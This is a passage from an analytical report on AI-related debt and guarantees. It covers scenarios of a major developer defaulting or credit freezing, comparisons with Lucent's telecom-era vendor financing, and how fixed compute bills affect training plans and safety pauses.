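Guarantees cause a second problem, because the total includes each one at its maximum possible payout. S&P expects to add about $37.7 billion to its measure of Nvidia's debt for the Ohio campus by fiscal 2032, a little over a third of the $105 billion maximum. The total also includes energy contracts, which a company would normally pay for out of revenue as it used the electricity. A fair debt-like value for the $3 trillion would therefore be well below that figure, but calculating it would require knowing how likely each guarantee is to fall due. In a slump that value would rise towards the maximum, because customers would default on the contracts that the guarantees cover.

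The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion, and warns that they could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) stresses that the figure measures obligations, not losses. The Fed's figures, $800 billion of debt and a further $3 trillion, add up to a similar total of about $3.8 trillion, but the two central banks count different companies. The British estimate includes SpaceX and leaves out Nvidia and Broadcom (Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026)).

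The banks' $1 trillion covers lending to large technology companies, data center developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities, so much of it is owed by borrowers with other sources of income. Most of the riskier debt is held outside the banks, by high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt vehicles and business development companies, which are funds that lend to smaller firms. Barr warned that a sell-off could be worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who cannot tell which funds hold the bad loans may sell their stakes in all of them.

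### If a large developer misses payments

The published contracts show roughly how the damage would spread if OpenAI's growth stalled in 2027, investors refused to put in more money, and the company stopped paying some of its suppliers.

1. Suppliers with unpaid bills lose money at once. OpenAI reportedly owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, about an eighth of the operating cash that Microsoft generated in a quarter. CoreWeave could be waiting for most of a year's bills.
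2. CoreWeave puts its own cash into the subsidiary that borrowed against OpenAI's contract. Once it reaches the limit on such payments, the lenders could declare a default and pursue CoreWeave itself.
3. Oracle has to keep paying landlords and bondholders with much less money coming in. S&P would probably cut its rating below investment grade, which would force some funds to sell its bonds.
4. All of these suppliers look for new tenants at the same time. Rents fall, and so does the value of chips that other borrowers have pledged, including the chips that Anthropic and xAI use.
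5. Developers suspend unfinished sites, and the chipmakers lose orders.

Oracle is the most exposed of the large companies. Under the reported contract, it expects an average of $60 billion a year from OpenAI, nearly twice the operating cash it generated in fiscal 2026. Microsoft has a contract of similar size, but OpenAI has recently been buying $10 billion a quarter from it. At that rate, Microsoft could cover a year of missed payments with less than one quarter's operating cash flow.

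Nvidia's losses would depend on when OpenAI failed. If it failed in 2027, before any lease in Ohio had begun, Nvidia would owe nothing there but would lose most of its $30 billion of OpenAI shares. Construction lenders would be left with half-built sites. A failure in 2032, with all nine phases open, could cost Nvidia tens of billions more.

The glut of chips might be smaller than the sums suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about three-fifths of their combined capacity, which works out at roughly a tenth of the world's total. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, it adds that much in:

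ln 1.1 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.10 years

or a little over a month. Many of OpenAI's users would also move to competitors, which would need capacity to serve them. Other companies could therefore absorb one developer's chips fairly quickly, at some discount, as long as demand elsewhere kept growing. They could not do so if OpenAI had failed because customers everywhere had stopped finding AI worth its price. The guarantees from Meta, Nvidia, Broadcom and Google would then fall due together.

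### If lenders stop refinancing

If customers keep paying but investors stop buying AI debt, companies with committed loans could continue to draw on them. CoreWeave, for example, can borrow under its $8.5 billion facility until June 2027. Other companies would have to rely on the cash they generate.

Most of the vehicles described earlier would survive this, because they repay their debt gradually out of rent. Alphabet and Oracle would not have to replace most of their bonds for years.

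If lending froze, hyperscalers would have to cut their plans. Analysts expected the five companies to spend $1,080 billion in 2027. If their operating cash flow grows 10% to 23%, they will generate about $800 billion to $890 billion. By spending all of it and stopping dividends and buybacks, they could roughly match their 2026 spending, but would fall 18% to 26% short of the total expected for 2027.

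The effect on neoclouds would be harsher. CoreWeave's building plans depend on new loans. If it stopped building, its customers' payments could probably still service most of its existing chip loans, but it would have to find tenants and chips for data centers whose leases have not started.

Some lenders are already short of money. According to a summary of the Fed's report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, prices of business development companies have fallen recently, funds are limiting withdrawals and more money is leaving than coming in. Hedge funds' borrowing is the highest since the data began in 2013, and Barr worries that a sharp fall in prices could force the funds to sell assets quickly, which would push prices down further. Investors could then stop lending to sound AI projects because they need the cash.

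### Tightening for weaker borrowers

Small data center developers are the most likely to need a new lender before their customer's contract ends. CleanSpark, which develops data centers in the United States, is the best example. In July 2026 it announced a twenty-year lease with a technology company of high credit quality for a site in Sandersville, Georgia (CleanSpark, 2026). In September it priced $2.276 billion of secured notes that run for only five years (CleanSpark, 2026). 东方财富网's *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026) links the notes to Meta. Investors paid 98.5 cents on the dollar and will earn 8.25% a year.

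Meta borrowed for five years at 5.85% in November. CleanSpark pays 2.4 points more on its notes, which adds about $55 million a year in interest, although both borrowers ultimately depend on Meta's cash. Part of the premium compensates lenders for the risk that CleanSpark fails to finish the site, and part for the risk that it cannot refinance.

The table illustrates the refinancing risk if CleanSpark still owes the full amount in 2031 and replaces it with a loan that it repays in equal yearly amounts over the next 15 years of rent.

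| Interest rate in 2031 | Yearly payment |
|---|---|
| 8.25% | $270 million |
| 12% | $334 million |

The rent would not rise to match. If $300 million a year of it remained after running costs, CleanSpark could afford the first loan but not the second. With the second, its shareholders would have to add money or give up the site, even if the tenant had never missed a payment.

The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* calls the terms "big concessions" and one of the clearest signs of trouble in financing data centers. The comparison with other developers supports a milder conclusion.

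| Borrower | Date | $ billion | Interest | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital | Late 2025 | 2.35 | 9.25%, sold at 97 cents on the dollar | 2030 |
| Applied Digital | March 2026 | 2.15 | 6.75% | 2031 |
| Hut 8 | April 2026 | 3.25 | 6.19% | 2042 |
| CleanSpark | September 2026 | 2.28 | 8.25% yield, sold at 98.5 cents | 2031 |

The terms of Applied Digital's two sales come from Lowenstein Sandler and Latham & Watkins (2026), law firms that worked on the sales. Hut 8's terms come from TheEnergyMag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192%* (2026). S&P and Fitch gave Hut 8's notes the lowest investment-grade rating, so the notes are not closely comparable to CleanSpark's.

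Between March and September, the rate for a five-year secured loan to a small developer rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Meta's own five-year rate rose by 1.65 points in the year to November, partly because government yields rose. CleanSpark's rate is therefore only weak evidence that investors have turned against low-rated borrowers in particular. Investors also ordered around $10 billion of CleanSpark's notes, more than four times the amount on sale. Applied Digital's late-2025 notes, however, had an even higher yield of about 10%.

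Other evidence is consistent with The Information's report. In the autumn of 2026, weaker AI borrowers were paying more but could still borrow. The Bank of England found that credit spreads had widened for lower-rated borrowers linked to AI, according to EconoTimes, and CoreWeave had to offer investors better terms on its August loan before they would buy it. Across the whole bond market, the Fed saw little change in investment-grade spreads and a slight rise in high-yield spreads.

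### The telecom precedent

In the late 1990s, equipment makers lent young telephone and internet companies money to buy their products. By 2000 Lucent, then one of the largest American makers of telephone equipment, had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees. One of the largest borrowers, a start-up called Winstar that sold wireless broadband to businesses, went bankrupt in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million.

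Lucent's accounts show that it set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer financing in fiscal 2001 and 2002. Its annual sales, excluding businesses it had sold or spun off, fell from $28.9 billion in fiscal 2000 to $12.3 billion in fiscal 2002, a drop almost five times the amount set aside. Lucent's loans had helped create sales that could not last, and customers that had paid with their own money also cut their orders.

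Nvidia's guarantees are about as large relative to its sales as Lucent's promises were, but much smaller relative to its profit.

| | Lucent, fiscal 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and guarantees for customers | $8.1 billion | $118 billion |
| Share of a year's sales | 24% | 25% |
| Time needed to earn that much profit | Almost 7 years | Less than 6 months |

Nvidia's figures assume that sales and profit continue at the rate of the latest quarter. The table leaves out its promises to buy unsold capacity and its shares in customers, which would raise its exposure. Even so, Nvidia could lose the full amount and stay solvent. A fall in orders would hurt it far more, as it did Lucent. Broadcom looks more like Lucent, since its promises for Anthropic far exceed its cash.

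Lucent also had conflicting interests as supplier and lender, and Broadcom now has the same conflict with Anthropic. A US bankruptcy court found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report more sales. The court ordered Lucent to return $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before Winstar failed.

The AI and telecom booms differ most in who is paying. Many of the telecom builders had little revenue and borrowed from the start. According to the Fed, the hyperscalers' strong cash flows reduced their need to borrow until this year. Barr said that the large cloud companies' cumulative spending and debt had not yet passed the telecom totals from the cycle that began in 1995, but according to Yicai's summary of the Fed's report, the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s.

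AI chips have also been in heavier use than the optical fiber laid during the telecom boom. By 2002 telecom companies were using only a few percent of their fiber, while AI chips have mostly been in use, although the chip shortage may be easing. The European Central Bank warns in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing makes the true level of demand hard to gauge. Demand was also hard to gauge from Lucent's order book in 1999.

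Chips also lose value faster than fiber. The fiber stayed useful for decades, so later internet companies could buy capacity cheaply after the investors had taken their losses. A chip that sits idle for three years loses much of its value, and a later buyer would get much use only from the buildings and grid connections.

### Reasons for confidence

A shortfall is far from certain. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have multiplied within a year, and even if both grew only half as fast next year, they would still add tens of billions of dollars in revenue. If AI revenue fell short, the hyperscalers could use their profits to make payments, and their debt is small compared with what they earn before depreciation.

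Borrowing in the wider economy is also moderate. The Federal Reserve's *Borrowing by Businesses and Households* shows that business and household debt both grew more slowly than the economy up to the spring of 2026. Yicai reports that business debt was still falling relative to output in the November report, though it remained in the top quarter of its historical range. AI borrowing is therefore growing quickly in a corporate sector that is adding little debt overall, unlike mortgage borrowing before 2008, when household debt as a whole was also growing quickly.

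Barr said he worried less about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital. The ECB judges that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their links to funds and other non-banks. In January 2026, before most of the year's borrowing took place, *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, called the risks to stability "moderate" as long as AI firms met high expectations for their earnings.

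In one week of November 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of value, Morningstar reports, and recovered only part of it. Some hedge funds cut their borrowing, which made the fall steeper, but the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that the damage to other markets was limited. The episode tested hedge funds more than leases and guarantees, because a fall in share prices does not oblige anyone to make a payment.

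Professional investors were more worried. In a New York Fed survey in September and October, 87% of 23 market contacts named AI as a leading risk to the financial system, up from half of 20 contacts in the spring. The group is small, and some had overpriced shares or AI-driven cyberattacks in mind.

### Investors' losses and training

The chips could stay in use after a default, because an insolvent company can usually keep operating under a court's protection, and creditors who take over a cluster earn nothing unless somebody uses it. Global Crossing, which built one of the largest fiber networks, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Its network kept running, and new investors bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million.

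Surviving AI developers could gain. If rents for computing power fell by 30%, the same budget would pay for 43% more of it (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43), and a developer with cash could train a larger model than planned. A failed developer would have to stop its training runs, and its staff and models would probably go to competitors.

Unbuilt sites are more at risk, because no lender has to finish them. The Ohio and El Paso campuses, and much of the capacity that Anthropic has reserved, will not open until 2028 or later. A crisis in 2027 would therefore do little harm to that year's training runs, but it could remove much of the new capacity planned for the end of the decade.

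The calculation from the previous section can be used to estimate the delay roughly. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on loan payments and uses $80 billion of equipment, with five-year loans at 8%. In year 1, lenders stop offering new loans. The developer keeps repaying its old loans and buys equipment with whatever cash is left.

| Equipment in use, $ billion | Loans continue, budget doubles yearly | Loans stop, budget doubles yearly | Loans stop, budget stays flat |
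|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stop | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Year 1 | 160 | 98 | 78 |
| Year 2 | 320 | 155 | 75 |
| Year 3 | 640 | 289 | 69 |

These figures are an original estimate that ignores improvements in chips and changes in their price. If lending stops but revenue keeps growing, the developer falls roughly a year behind, with about as much computing power in year 2 as it would otherwise have had in year 1. If revenue stalls as well, the developer can barely replace the equipment that wears out, and its largest training run can grow only by taking chips from other work. If revenue falls, it cannot make the payments on its existing loans.

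If lending stopped for all their customers, chipmakers would have to cut prices, which would soften some of these effects. Developers could also protect their most important training run. A run like GPT-6 Astra takes such a small share of OpenAI's compute spending that the company could lose a large part of its budget and still afford one. It would have to divide what remained between the experiments behind the run and service to paying users. Those users bring in cash immediately, so a company under pressure from its creditors would probably cut research first.

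### Do fixed bills make it harder to pause training?

Developers might want to stop a training run for safety reasons, for example if tests found that a model was dangerous. How their contracts would affect that decision can only be inferred, because the contracts contain no terms about why a customer leaves its chips idle.

A pause saves money if the developer's contract charges only for use, but not under a take-or-pay contract, which charges for the chips even when they sit idle. For the 100,000-chip cluster behind Astra, three idle months would waste about $0.7 billion, or 1.4% of a yearly revenue of $50 billion. For a cluster of 400,000 similar chips, they would waste about $2.8 billion, or nearly 6%. These sums are unpleasant but affordable, and they are upper limits because the developer could use the chips to serve customers or run safety experiments instead.

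Lost growth could cost much more. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Another 45% rise would bring it to $24.4 billion in the next quarter, so a pause that stopped all growth would cost it $7.6 billion in revenue. Assuming no growth is extreme, because existing models would keep attracting customers for a while. But Anthropic needs growth to pay for the commitments it cannot cancel, which come to $11 billion to $22 billion a quarter if they fall due evenly over five to ten years. A developer with large fixed bills might have to ask investors for money in the middle of a safety problem, when one with small bills could wait for its revenue to recover.

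Competition may discourage a developer from pausing more than its bills do, because a developer that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals whether or not it has debts. If all developers paused together, none would lose customers to another, but they would all have spare chips at once and could not rent them out for much. Creditors can also restrain spending, since a lender such as Broadcom would want Anthropic to spend cautiously.

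The effect of a shortfall depends heavily on contract terms, which developers can negotiate in advance. Anthropic could defer rent on some chips under Broadcom's notes and leave its SpaceX contract at short notice, but it cannot cancel most of its commitments.
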